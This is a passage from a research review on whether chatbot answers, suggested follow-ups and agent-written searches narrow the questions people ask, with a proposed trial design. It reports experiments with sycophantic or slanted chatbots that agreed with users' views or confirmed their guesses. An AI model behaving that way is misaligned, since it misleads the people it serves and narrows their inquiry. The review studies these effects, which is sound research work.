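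The most striking numbers come from a regression, not from the random assignment. The regression predicted the next query's embedding, with a coefficient of 0.728 for the previous query and 0.398 for the chosen headline. Poudel and colleagues conclude that about 65% of the next query's direction came from the user's previous query and 35% from the headline. But the previous query had brought up the headlines, and the user then picked one, so users staying on the same subject could produce these numbers, as in the WildChat regression.

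As a check, the researchers replaced each headline with a randomly shuffled one. The next query was more similar to the real headline than to the shuffled one, by 0.036 in cosine similarity. This difference could still arise because people keep searching on the same topic, since a shuffled headline usually comes from a search on another subject.

Their data allow a better comparison. They labelled about 44 headlines per query, but people saw only three. Comparing each person's next query with both the displayed and the hidden headlines from the same search would hold the subject roughly constant. Random assignment partly determined which headlines people saw, so this comparison could be close to an experiment.

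The similarity between queries and earlier headlines fell by 0.0048 with each round, which Poudel and colleagues interpret as the headlines' influence fading. But it could also have fallen because people gradually moved on to other subjects.

In the randomized comparison, by contrast, people in the conflict and strategy groups typed queries that were less similar to the headline they had just chosen than people in the control group did. Queries in the human-interest and single-event groups were also less similar, but these differences were not statistically significant. The broad-trends group did not differ from the control group.

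Random assignment means the filtering caused these differences, but the frames may not be the reason. Filtered headlines came from further down the results and may have been less relevant to the query. If people simply stuck to their subject, their next query would match these headlines less well. This would explain the result for broad trends, the most common frame at 36% of headlines, because enough of them usually appeared near the top of the results. It doesn't explain the result for single events, which made up only 7% of headlines and so should have shown the largest drop.

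One analysis covered the full loop, from headlines to a query and back to headlines. Between the first and second searches, the share of conflict headlines among the results rose by 8.9 percentage points more in the conflict group than in the control group (p = 0.015). This difference would not be significant after correcting for tests of five frames, and the other frames showed smaller or inconsistent changes.

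These figures give a rough loop gain. Conflict headlines made up 18% of all results but nearly all of what the conflict group saw, an increase of about 82 points. If that increase led to 8.9 points more conflict in the next results, the gain was 8.9/82, or about 0.11. This gain is for framing, not diversity, and is probably too high because it uses the largest of several estimates.

The effect didn't grow over the six rounds, which lasted a few minutes. However, the filter fixed the frame of the headlines in every round, so a query that leaned towards conflict could not bring the user more conflict headlines. The experiment therefore can't show whether a small effect would grow if people's queries changed the headlines they saw.

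A researcher could use the same data to test narrowing more directly. Each filtered group saw a narrower mix of frames than the control group, so the researcher could compare the range of topics in the filtered and control groups' later queries. With about 500 people in the filtered groups and 100 in the control group, this test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, but would usually miss a much smaller one.

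### Chatbots that agree or disagree with the user

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports two experiments on confirmatory queries, which are questions worded to favour what the asker already believes. Participants researched universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities or student debt relief, then wrote a short essay. Each person's score was the percentage of their queries that favoured their existing view minus the percentage that went against it. Someone with three queries in favour and two against would score 20%.

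In the first experiment, 115 people used either web search, a GPT-4 chatbot or the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same 47 documents. The average share of queries that were confirmatory was 1.46% with web search, 15.00% with the plain chatbot and 16.15% with the chatbot with links. The difference from web search was statistically significant for both chatbots. People typed three or four queries each, so the difference is about one extra confirmatory query for every two people.

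This experiment can't show that the answers caused the difference, because people may phrase requests differently in a chat. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* compared chat with menus and has the same problem. The score also includes each person's first query, typed before they had read any answer. Comparing first queries alone would show how much of the difference was there from the start.

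The effects on opinion were mixed. After the search, participants rated how much they agreed with two articles, one from each side of the issue. On a five-point scale, chatbot users agreed with their own side's article 1.8–1.9 points more than with the opposing one, while the gap for web-search users was 0.8 points. But the groups did not differ in how much their attitudes changed or in how one-sided their essays were.

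The second experiment is more relevant because everyone used a chatbot and only its slant varied. One version agreed with the user's existing view, one opposed it and one was neutral. The slanted versions searched only neutral documents and those on one side, and their instructions told the model to favor that side. The number of participants is 223 in the methods section but 213 in the introduction. The 75 people in the neutral group came from the first experiment, so only the agreeing and opposing groups were recruited together.

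| Average outcome | Agreeing chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory-query score | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Attitude change towards existing view (6-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Supporting minus opposing sentences in the essay | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Extra agreement with the article on their own side | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |

The agreeing chatbot raised the confirmatory-query score by about one standard deviation compared with either the neutral or the opposing chatbot. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the opposing one didn't significantly change queries, attitudes or article ratings. Its users wrote more balanced essays, but that difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

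The effect on later queries was probably larger than the table suggests. People averaged 3.7 queries, and the chatbot's slant could not have affected the first. If only the other 2.7 changed, the 31-point difference between the agreeing and opposing chatbots becomes about 42 points for those queries.

The narrowness of the sources doesn't explain these results on its own. Both slanted chatbots drew on a narrower set of documents than the neutral one. If people just followed up on whatever they read, the opposing chatbot would have shifted their queries towards the other side, but it didn't. People may have taken up the chatbot's slant only when it matched their own. They also rated the agreeing chatbot as no more biased than the neutral one, but noticed the opposing chatbot's slant.

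The score also measures only the direction of queries, not their range. Someone who asks whether universal health care raises taxes, lengthens waiting times and drives doctors away scores 100% despite covering three topics. The second experiment is good evidence that answers can influence later questions, but it doesn't show that answers narrow those questions.

### Tests with newer models

Sharma and colleagues used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and models have changed a great deal since then. Nobody appears to have repeated their query measurements with a model from 2025 or 2026. Several newer experiments used similar tasks but measured other outcomes.

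In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 194 people to research a debated topic, such as school uniforms, with either a search engine or a chatbot running GPT-5 mini. The groups did not differ significantly in how many new arguments they listed afterwards or in how well they explained their position. These outcomes don't show whether the chatbot users' questions were more confirmatory.

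*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) used an essay task with a chatbot to compare showing no sources with four ways of displaying them. People wrote an average of 4.4 to 4.8 prompts across conditions, and neither the number nor the length of prompts differed significantly. The researchers left the content of the prompts for later work. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) randomly varied the slant of AI information about ranked-choice voting and how much the AI flattered the user. Slant strongly affected attitudes and flattery affected them less, but the results don't cover what people asked next.

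The closest test of a loop with a recent model used a number puzzle. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, people stated a guess and how sure they were, then GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. Someone who guesses "increases by 2" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel confirmed, while 2-8-14 shows that the guess is too narrow.

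Only 5.9% of people found the rule when the model had no special instructions about which sequences to choose. The figure was 8.4% when the model was told to confirm the user's guess, 14.1% when it was told to contradict the guess, and 29.5% when the sequences came from a fixed random list.

The random list did not depend on the user's message, so the difference of 23.6 percentage points between it and the ordinary model is an estimate of how much tailoring replies to the message reduced people's rate of discovering the rule. Batista and Griffiths made this comparison as an exploratory analysis. Random even numbers are also unusually helpful for discovering this particular rule, and people stated guesses rather than choosing what to ask.

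In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed the largest experiment with data on later queries. In it, 37,561 Washington Post readers saw either ordinary search results or the same results below an AI answer. Readers who got AI answers searched for slightly more popular topics, by 0.4 to 1.2 places in a ranking of 58 topics, depending on the method. Not all of these differences were statistically significant. The analysis counted all searches, including each reader's first, which they typed before seeing an answer. The trial also tested adding an AI answer rather than changing how broad the answer was.

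### When people's own contributions stay varied

An early writing experiment found no sign that a model with less varied output made the text people wrote themselves more alike. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 writers to produce 300 argumentative essays on ten topics. The writers worked alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. When using a model, they could press a key to get five possible continuations, which they could accept, edit or ignore. They accepted one about 70% of the time, and the models wrote roughly a third of each assisted essay.

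InstructGPT's suggestions were more alike than GPT-3's, and so were the essays written with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between the main points of two essays on the same topic was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The researchers recorded every keystroke, so they could separate the model's text from the writer's. The extra similarity came from the model's text, while the writers' own points were about equally similar whichever model they used.

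Padmakumar and He conclude that the risk of a feedback loop between user and model may be limited, but note that repeated use could change this. The writer's share of the text could also look varied even if the model had narrowed their thinking, because if the model makes the obvious points first, the writer may add only unusual ones. The researchers warn that these contributions are not directly comparable with complete essays by people writing alone. Participants also had no chance to ask a narrower question, because they got suggestions by pressing a key.

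Seeing AI output can increase the variety of people's ideas. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), people submitted ideas after seeing many, few or no AI-generated examples. The ideas from people who saw many examples differed more from each other than the control group's did. A random pair of ideas from the high-exposure group would be more different than a random pair from the control group about 65% of the time. This is evidence about ideas, though, and people who pick up new ideas may still ask the same kinds of questions.

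### A trial of broad and narrow answers

The missing experiment would give people broad or narrow answers at random for several weeks and measure the range of their questions. Lee and colleagues recommend a similar approach for news search, with researchers keeping the queries and source articles fixed and varying the content of the answers.

The trial would assign each user to one group for its whole length. When someone asks a question with several good answers, the system would then:

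1. list the accurate points that an answer could make, such as eight causes of bad sleep;
2. write a narrow answer about the three most common points and a broad answer about all eight, both of the same length;
3. check both answers for errors and count their distinct claims;
4. show the user the version for their group.

If broad and narrow answers are the same length, the narrow ones have room for more detail on each point, so the trial would compare breadth with depth. Writing a 200-word chatbot answer involves the same trade-off. A third group given ordinary answers would show which of the two versions current chatbots' answers resemble more.

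Everyone in the narrow group should get the same three causes. If the system picked three at random for each person, the group as a whole would still read about all eight, so collective diversity might not fall. The system should also never leave out safety information. If the bad sleeper mentions gasping for air at night, both versions must cover breathing disorders.

The main outcome should be the questions that open new conversations, because nobody has prompted them. Clicks on suggested questions and replies to the chatbot's own questions should not count. Researchers could sort the opening questions into topics and calculate

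question diversity = chance that two of a user's questions, picked at random, are on different topics.

If someone asks six questions about sleep, three about cooking and one about tax, 27 of the 45 pairs of questions are on different topics, so the score is 0.6. Unlike the effective number of topics, this score doesn't tend to rise just because someone asks more questions, which matters because the answers may change how often people ask. In the newspaper trial, 21.6% of searches with an AI answer led straight to another search, compared with 10.4% of those without one.

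A reasonable schedule would be two weeks of ordinary answers, eight weeks of broad or narrow ones, and another two weeks of ordinary answers. The first two weeks provide a baseline. If the groups still differ in the last two, the answers have changed people's habits. Changes in belief are a separate outcome. Broader search results can make people more likely to reconsider their views, according to Tulane University's *The silent force behind online echo chambers?*, but those people may not change what they ask next.

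The trial could also measure the loop gain. Researchers would take the opening questions from both groups, put them all to the same ordinary chatbot, and count the claims in its answers:

loop gain = difference in claims between the ordinary answers / difference in claims between the assigned answers.

Suppose the answers assigned to the narrow group contained five fewer claims than those assigned to the broad group, and the ordinary answers to the narrow group's questions contained 0.1 fewer. The gain would be 0.1/5 = 0.02, so the loop would add only about 2% to any narrowing.

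### Sample size

For two equal groups, the number of users needed per group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size.

| Effect (standard deviations) | Users per group | If 20% leave | If only half of the answers differ |
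|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 6,400 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 8,000 | 25,600 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 160,000 |

An effect of 0.05 would put the average user in the broad group at about the 52nd percentile of the narrow group. Nobody would notice the difference in one person, but it could matter across a very large population. The first experiment by Sharma and colleagues had about 38 people per group, enough to detect effects of about 0.65.

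The last column matters because many questions have only one good answer, and the trial can't vary the breadth of the answers to those questions. If half of a user's answers are the same in both groups, the effect is likely to be about half as large, and the trial needs four times as many users. Recruiting people who often ask open questions would reduce the number of users needed, and so would adjusting for each user's diversity before the trial. If that diversity has a correlation of 0.5 with their diversity during the trial, the adjustment reduces the required number by a quarter, from 6,400 to 4,800.

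Trials of this size are feasible. The newspaper trial enrolled 37,561 readers in 38 days. Its groups were unequal in size, but it had about as much statistical power as a trial with 15,500 people in each group, enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.03.

The newspaper assigned readers by browser cookie, so one person with two devices could end up in both groups. It didn't disclose the assignment code, and the groups differed slightly but significantly before their first search. Adjusting for those differences barely changed the results, but even a small imbalance could be as large as an effect of 0.02. A trial of answer breadth should assign people by account and publish the assignment code.

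### Dropout, contact between users and fixed outcomes

People who dislike their answers may stop using the chatbot, and this may happen more often in one group than another. In the number puzzle, people who got random sequences saw the most useful evidence but were the most likely to leave without finishing. In that group, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who got confirming sequences.

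Unequal dropout can make the groups' scores differ even if the answers have no effect. Suppose that people who leave would have scored 0.5 standard deviations lower than those who stay, whichever answers they got. If 10% leave the broad group and 20% leave the narrow group, those who remain in the narrow group will score 0.05 standard deviations higher on average than those who remain in the broad group. This bias is as large as the effect the trial is designed to detect, and enrolling more people doesn't remove it.

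Researchers should report how many people dropped out of each group and try to follow up a random sample of them. They could pay these people to list the questions they would ask about a few set subjects. They should also calculate how much those who left would have to differ from those who stayed to overturn the result.

Contact between users causes a different problem. If someone in the broad group tells a colleague in the narrow group about sleep apnoea, the colleague may ask about it too, and the difference between the groups shrinks. Assigning whole workplaces or schools to one version would reduce this, but it requires more people because colleagues tend to ask similar things. The required number grows by a factor of

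1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of users per workplace and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between workplaces. With 20 users per workplace and ρ = 0.02, the factor is 1.38, and 6,400 users per group become about 8,800.

Assigning whole workplaces also helps researchers measure collective diversity, because each workplace provides its own collective score. If the trial assigns individuals instead, each group has only one collective score, and researchers have to estimate its uncertainty by resampling users, as Lee and colleagues did for reading.

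Finally, the researchers should publish their main outcome measure, the list of topics, the weeks the study covers and the rules for excluding people before they see any results. Question diversity can be measured in many ways, and some measures can show an effect by chance. With 20 independent measures and no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%. A pilot can show whether the chosen measure works. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues had planned to subtract the number of arguments people listed before the task from the number they listed afterwards. Most people didn't repeat their earlier arguments, so the difference was meaningless and the team had to change the measure after collecting the data.

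The plan should also state which effects would be too small to matter. With 40,000 users per group, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.014 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so an estimate near zero would rule out an effect of 0.02. The same estimate from 40 users per group would not rule out an effect of 0.4.

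## Separating the effect of the answer from the effect of the interface

A chat system differs from a search page in more than its answers. It usually shows no menu of what is available, and asking for something new means writing a message instead of clicking. It may also suggest the next question or search the web for the user. Any of these differences could change what people ask, even if the answers are as broad as a page of search results. The answers are therefore only one possible cause when chatbot users and search users ask different questions, as they did in the first experiment by Sharma and colleagues.

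### Three interfaces to one catalogue

Allu and Kagan addressed this problem in their live-events experiment, *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, by keeping the content the same and changing the interface. They copied about 4,000 New York events from Ticketmaster and asked 362 people from New York and New Jersey to find the one they would most like to attend. To measure how much people valued the event they picked, the researchers had them choose between it and sums of money up to $50. One participant in 20 received a ticket or the money.

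One group used drop-down menus for date and category (music, sports, or arts and theatre), plus a search box that matched exact text. Another group had only a chat window, and the rest had both. To check that the interfaces returned the same events for the same query, Allu and Kagan wrote 2,000 queries, each giving the category, date and part of the title of a randomly chosen event. The menus always found the event, and the chatbot found it about 98% of the time. This check doesn't cover vague requests. The interfaces also ordered results differently, with the menus listing events by date and the chat listing the closest matches to the query first.

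| Average per person | Menus (104 people) | Chat (156) | Both (102) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories searched, out of 3 | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Categories among the events displayed | 2.47 | 2.10 | 2.33 |
| Typed queries | 1.72 | 3.91 | 1.20 |
| Queries for things not in the catalogue | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| Minutes spent searching | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |
| Value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |

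Chat users searched the fewest categories, even though the events on their screens came from 2.1 categories on average. Allu and Kagan's explanation is that people without a menu ask for what they think the catalogue contains, and the results reflect those guesses. One chat user asked for food-related events, but the catalogue had none, as the menu would have shown.

Questions can therefore narrow without anything making the system's answers narrower. A comparison of chat with search could show the pattern that a feedback loop predicts even if the loop gain were zero. The experiment doesn't rule out some effect of the answers, though, because chat users saw events from about 8 subgenres, such as jazz or musicals, while menu users saw about 14. Narrower queries could have caused this difference, but so could putting the closest matches first.

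Allu and Kagan warn against directly comparing the category counts of chat and menu users, because switching category takes much less effort in a menu. Across all groups, each extra category searched was associated with a $2.10 higher value for the chosen event. But people who search more may already be more interested, so the data can't show whether getting chat users to search more widely would help them.

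The result also depends on the measure. Chat users typed more subgenre names (1.02) than people who had only menus (0.59) or both chat and menus (0.48). This count leaves out anything people found by clicking, so it favours chat as much as the category count favours menus.

The queries for missing events are weaker evidence than they look. Chat users made about twice as many of these queries as menu users, but they also typed more than twice as many queries overall. The rate per typed query was about 0.30 with chat, 0.35 with menus and 0.30 with both. The researchers' matching rules also misclassified some queries, such as "radio city", which they counted as missing although Radio City Music Hall was a venue in the catalogue.

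The loss in value occurred among people who said they had started with no particular event in mind, about a third of the sample. Among them, chat users valued their choice an estimated $15.89 less than menu users and $21.14 less than people with both interfaces. These estimates allow for values above the $50 limit, so the gaps in recorded values would be smaller. The interface made no significant difference to value for the other participants. However, participants described their aim only after the search, so a frustrating chat could have influenced what they said.

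Effort may be part of the reason. Writing queries and waiting for replies took an estimated 37% of a chat session, compared with 3% of a menu session. Chat users were also more likely to choose one of the first ten events displayed (63% compared with 49%). Allu and Kagan call this "prompting fatigue", but they acknowledge that some people may have stopped early because the list held nothing better.

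The researchers randomly assigned chat users to GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 and found no significant differences in value, satisfaction or time. This is a weak test because each model had only about 50 users. For value, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2 compared with GPT-4.1 mini runs from about $15 lower to $6 higher. All three groups had the same system for turning messages into searches, so the result doesn't show what happens when a better model also writes the searches.

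A further experiment could vary both the answers and the interface. Some people would get broad answers and others narrow ones, and half of each group would also see a list of topics they could ask about. If broad answers led to more varied questions only for people without the list, the list would be a good substitute for broader answers. This comparison needs a large sample, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting one overall effect of the same size.

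### Eight days with ChatGPT or Google

People also need time to form habits, and a chatbot may store information about its users. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) randomly assigned 80 people to learn about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google. On each of eight days, participants spent at least ten minutes on an assigned topic and wrote a diary entry about how they had searched. The Google users added "-ai" to their searches to hide the AI Overviews. The Overviews could have changed the comparison, since *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people clicked a result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to those without one.

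ChatGPT users began with a narrow question in 32.65% of their diary entries, compared with 3.57% for Google users. They described browsing without a specific need in 9.18% of entries, compared with 44.29% for Google users. The diaries suggest several reasons for the difference. One person gave ChatGPT their height, weight and activity level and asked how much of each nutrient they needed, while a Google user searched for the amounts in a balanced meal. The same ChatGPT user reopened an earlier chat and continued from there. In these cases the question was narrower from the start, and the personal details may well have made the answer more useful.

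Another ChatGPT user asked a general question and received a personalized guide because the system had saved their details the day before. This narrow answer could then have influenced the user's next question. Researchers who read only that day's chat would not see that the saved details had narrowed the answer.

Mittal and colleagues caution against treating these percentages as measurements. Only 14 of the 40 ChatGPT users and 21 of the 40 Google users completed the study. Those 14 ChatGPT users each contributed seven entries, 98 in total, so five people who always started narrowly could account for every narrow start.

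On the final test, ChatGPT users scored 11.62 out of 17 and Google users 12.86. The reported p-value of 0.069 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.14. Among participants who finished, 57% of the ChatGPT users had been to college or university, compared with 76% of the Google users.

The largest gap was on a question about reading a nutrition label, which 57% of ChatGPT users and 95% of Google users answered correctly. Some ChatGPT users wrote that they had wanted to see real labels, so the gap may reflect the kind of material each system showed more than the range of questions people asked. The gap also wouldn't remain statistically significant after correcting for testing nine questions separately.

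*Search or Chat?*, the experiment on debated topics by Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, found no such disadvantage. Chatbot users listed an average of 2.77 new arguments, compared with 2.58 for search users. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 fewer arguments for chatbot users to 0.8 more, so a large loss is unlikely. Reasoning scores were almost equal, at 2.82 and 2.85 out of 4. But chatbot users spent longer, about eight minutes compared with five and a half.

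The two studies used different tasks. In the debate study, someone can do well without asking varied questions, because most adults already know some arguments about school uniforms or vegetarian diets, and a chatbot can list more in a single reply. The nutrition test required people to apply what they had learned, for example by judging a meal plan. It also came after eight days, long enough for people to build on old chats and for ChatGPT to use saved details. The debate study had one session, with no earlier conversations to draw on.

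The results may not conflict. The 1.24-point difference on the nutrition test has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 2.9, which includes zero. Neither study scored the variety of people's questions, so both provide better evidence about learning than about narrowing.

### Questions that the system writes

Many chatbots show suggested follow-up questions that the user can click. This removes most of the effort of asking, but the system then writes the next question. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in an assistant from the Chinese search company Baidu.

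A language model receives the user's question, the assistant's answer, the earlier conversation and a profile with details such as age and interests. It also receives other questions from sessions in which people asked something similar. It then writes three suggestions. In one example, a question about fasting and metabolism leads to suggestions about insulin sensitivity, methods for beginners and preserving muscle.

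The researchers tuned these suggestions to clicks as follows:

1. They used 14 days of logs to train a second model to predict whether people would click a suggestion.
2. The language model wrote several lists of suggestions for the same conversation, and the second model estimated how many clicks each would get.
3. They trained the language model to favour lists with many predicted clicks over lists with very few.
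4. They adjusted the click model to suit the new suggestions and repeated the process.

| Version | Change in click rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | – | 85.63 |
| Tuned to predicted clicks | +60% | 65.73 |
| Tuned to predicted clicks and diversity | +70% | 86.04 |

Tuning for clicks alone made the suggestions much less diverse. Min and colleagues attribute this to similarities among the most-clicked suggestions. Rewarding diversity as well restored the diversity score without reducing clicks. The final version included other improvements, but removing only the diversity reward lowered clicks slightly. A company that wants clicks may have a reason to keep suggestions varied.

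The diversity score depends on whether each suggestion differs from the user's question, the answer and the other suggestions. It doesn't compare the suggestions that different people see. If everyone who slept badly got the same three suggestions, about snoring, medicines and worry, the score could be high while collective diversity fell.

Recommender systems, which choose posts, videos or products for people, have a well-known feedback loop. People can click only on what the system shows them, and the system uses those clicks to choose what to show next. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026) cites earlier research in which recommendations based on other users' preferences reduced the variety of content over time. It also cites a Facebook study in which both the ranking system and people's own choices made what people saw more politically uniform.

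Suggested questions could create a similar loop in two ways. Clicks train the model, and each clicked suggestion presumably enters the log as a user's question, which the system can then use when writing suggestions for others. Min and colleagues did not test for such a loop. Its strength would depend largely on how often people accept suggestions, since a chat user can ignore them and type something else.

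There are few good figures on how often people accept suggestions. *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (Zerhoudi and Granitzer, 2026) reports an acceptance rate of 36.4% among 18 people at a university who used a browser extension. The extension gave advice on web searches rather than suggesting follow-up questions in a chat. It made no suggestion when the user's next step seemed obvious or very uncertain, which may have raised the rate.

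People used the extension for a week without suggestions and then for two weeks with them. Their queries grew from 3.5 to 4.1 words, and the number of queries per session fell from 6.8 to 5.2. Zerhoudi and Granitzer interpret this as more efficient searching, but they had no control group. When someone accepted advice to make a search more specific, the extension also became more likely to offer that kind of advice again.

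In the eight-day study, people described following a system's suggestion or returning to an earlier interaction in 4.08% of ChatGPT entries and 5.00% of Google entries. Each entry covers a whole session and people may not mention every click, so these figures aren't acceptance rates. Suggestions can also annoy people who don't accept them. One participant, who was asking about science, complained that ChatGPT's prompts kept steering the conversation towards diets.

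A simple calculation shows how acceptance could affect the loop. Suppose 20% of bad sleepers would ask about caffeine next if they had to type the question, and 36% of people click a suggestion instead. The result depends on how the system chooses its suggestions:

- **In proportion to the log.** If 20% of logged follow-ups are about caffeine, so are 20% of suggestions, and the share stays at 20%. If a news story raised it by 10 percentage points for one round, 3.6 points would remain after the next round and 1.3 after another. The loop gain is 0.36.
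- **Always the most common follow-up.** If that is caffeine, its share jumps to 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.20, or about 49%. It then stays there unless people accept more suggestions or start typing about caffeine more often.

The choice of suggestions can therefore matter more than the loop gain. In the second case, most of the narrowing happens in the first round.

Suggestions can also broaden what people ask. *Quality Over Clicks* (2026) includes instructions for a shopping assistant that require the model to suggest narrower follow-ups after a broad request and alternative or exploratory ones after a specific request.

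Xie and Qi, who work at the social media company Xiaohongshu, tested a more active approach. After someone had browsed for a while, their system described the feed, for example as mostly food and fashion, and offered options such as more travel or something completely new. In a laboratory study with 28 people, users explored 7.4 categories on average with this system and 4.1 when they had to start a chat themselves. The typical user of the system typed nothing. However, the system mixed new content into the feed, so people may have come across some of the extra categories without looking for them.

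Interviews before that study suggest why clicking helped. Nine of the 12 people interviewed wanted something different from their feeds but couldn't say what. An empty chat box is little help to them, as it was to people in the events experiment who had no event in mind.

### Queries that AI agents write

When an assistant searches the web, it writes the search query instead of the user. How often assistants search depends on the model. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 14% of 1,000 test prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. In the study's logs, donated by 613 users of four chatbots, successive searches became narrower, with more exact dates, places and names.

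This can narrow the answer to a broad question. Suppose the bad sleeper asks only why they sleep badly. If the first results mention caffeine, the assistant might next search for how long caffeine stays in the body, then for how much caffeine is in green tea. The final answer could be mostly about caffeine, which the person never asked about.

AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps, seem to take search terms from what they retrieve. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analyzed 14.44 million search requests that agents sent to a research service. On average, 54% of the new terms in a query had appeared in earlier results from the same session. Some of these terms may not have come from the results. Pages about insomnia usually contain the word "apnoea", for example, but an agent may use it without having read them. Counting matches with results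 from another session on the same topic would give a baseline for such coincidences.

Ning and colleagues also found that the pattern depends on the task. Fact-finding sessions became more repetitive, while sessions that required reasoning remained exploratory. The researchers grouped queries into sessions partly by similarity of meaning, so a query on a very different subject would usually start a new session. Their data may therefore leave out the largest changes of subject.

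Similar queries tend to return the same pages. *ITER* (2026) covers 26,482 agent runs and reports an average cosine similarity of 0.657 between one query and the next, compared with 0.237 for queries from different runs. All ten results of the first search were new, but on average only 7.6 were new in the second and 3.9 in each search from the eighth onwards. Part of this fall is expected, because all the queries in a run serve one task and the agent has already found many of the relevant pages.

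Agents don't always narrow their searches step by step, though. According to *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026), they tend to alternate between substantially rewording a query and resubmitting an old one. They add or remove individual terms only in the early steps.

Researchers can also stop an agent after a search, save its task and history, and restart it many times from that point, which they can't do with a person. They can give it broad results in half the runs and narrow results in the other half. The agent's purpose is the same in every run, so a difference in the next queries must come from the results. Running those queries through the same search engine would show how much of the original difference in breadth remains, which is the loop gain for that agent.

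## Following people beyond the chat: searches, clicks and reading

Chat logs don't record what people do outside the chat, so a conversation that looks narrow may be one step in a broad search. The bad sleeper might ask a chatbot three questions about caffeine, then search the web for sleep apnoea and read a forum thread about snoring. The chat log would contain only the caffeine questions. Browsing records include the searches and page visits, but most leave out what people typed to the chatbot, so they are better evidence of where people go for information than of what they ask next.

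### Sessions with an assistant and sessions with a search engine

In *The New Shape of Search*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) linked people's use of AI assistants, mostly ChatGPT and Gemini, to the rest of their browsing. Their data come from people in the United States and Britain who agreed to run metering software on their devices in February 2026. Iannelli and Ai split each person's activity into sessions, starting a new one after 30 minutes of inactivity.

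In 34.1% of sessions with an assistant, people made no recorded visit to a search engine or any other website. When the same people used a search engine without an assistant, they visited no other website in 19.5% of sessions. Among people who had both kinds of session, the average difference was 13.0 percentage points, and a repeat of the analysis in March gave 13.6. The counting method slightly favors a smaller difference, because a web search counts as leaving an assistant session, but a second search doesn't count as leaving a search session.

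About two-thirds of assistant sessions included other web activity. People had been on the web before their first message to the assistant in 51.9% of sessions, and they went there after their last message in 42.7%. A person's search often starts before the opening question in a chat log, and something they had just read may have prompted that question.

The shares depend heavily on definitions and on who took part. Counting every session equally, the share with no outside step was 46.9% with a 15-minute limit on inactivity and 29.2% with a 60-minute limit. Counting every person equally, it was 50.9% in the United States and 20.7% in Britain, and in both countries it was higher than for search sessions. The software did not record use of assistants' phone apps.

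Both authors work for Scrunch AI, an AI search company, and they don't say how many people they studied. They make no causal claim. People may bring assistants more tasks that need no website, such as rewriting an email, and a session with no step outside the chat could have ended in success or frustration.

In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) counted the websites in each session for 226 US users of the Chrome browser. Among people who used chatbots, sessions averaged 20.8 websites when they combined a chatbot with a search engine, 17.1 with only a search engine, and about 6 with only a chatbot.

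Most of that last gap reflects session length. When Gholami and colleagues compared sessions by the same person and adjusted for length, chatbot-only sessions had about half a website fewer than search-only ones, a difference that was not significant. Combined sessions still had about two more. However, if answers reduce the number of websites people visit by ending sessions early, the adjustment would hide that effect.

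### Searches after people start using ChatGPT

Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed the desktop browsing of 45,386 US households from October 2024 to July 2025. During that time OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Search, which lets ChatGPT search the web before it answers.

Their first comparison covers 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly, meaning at least three weeks in a row. It compares each household with others that had not yet started but later did. Before they started, the 1,008 households averaged 35 searches a week on Google, Bing and Yahoo. The table shows the estimated change in weekly searches.

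| Weeks since starting | All households | Started before 5 February 2025 | Started later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | +8.8 | +13.0 | +6.2 |
| 4–19 | −5.7 | −0.5 | −14.8 |
| 20–30 | −13.8 | −13.7 | no estimate |

Searches rose at first and then fell by about 39%. Answers could have prompted the extra searches, but a household might also start using ChatGPT because it has begun a job hunt or another project that requires a lot of searching. The later fall could partly reflect the end of that project.

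The date in the table is when OpenAI opened ChatGPT Search to people without an account. Searches fell sooner in households that started using ChatGPT after that date, which suggests that access to the web helped ChatGPT replace search engines. This evidence is weak because a test found differences between the two groups even before they started, and Shi and colleagues chose their method for comparing the groups after trying others.

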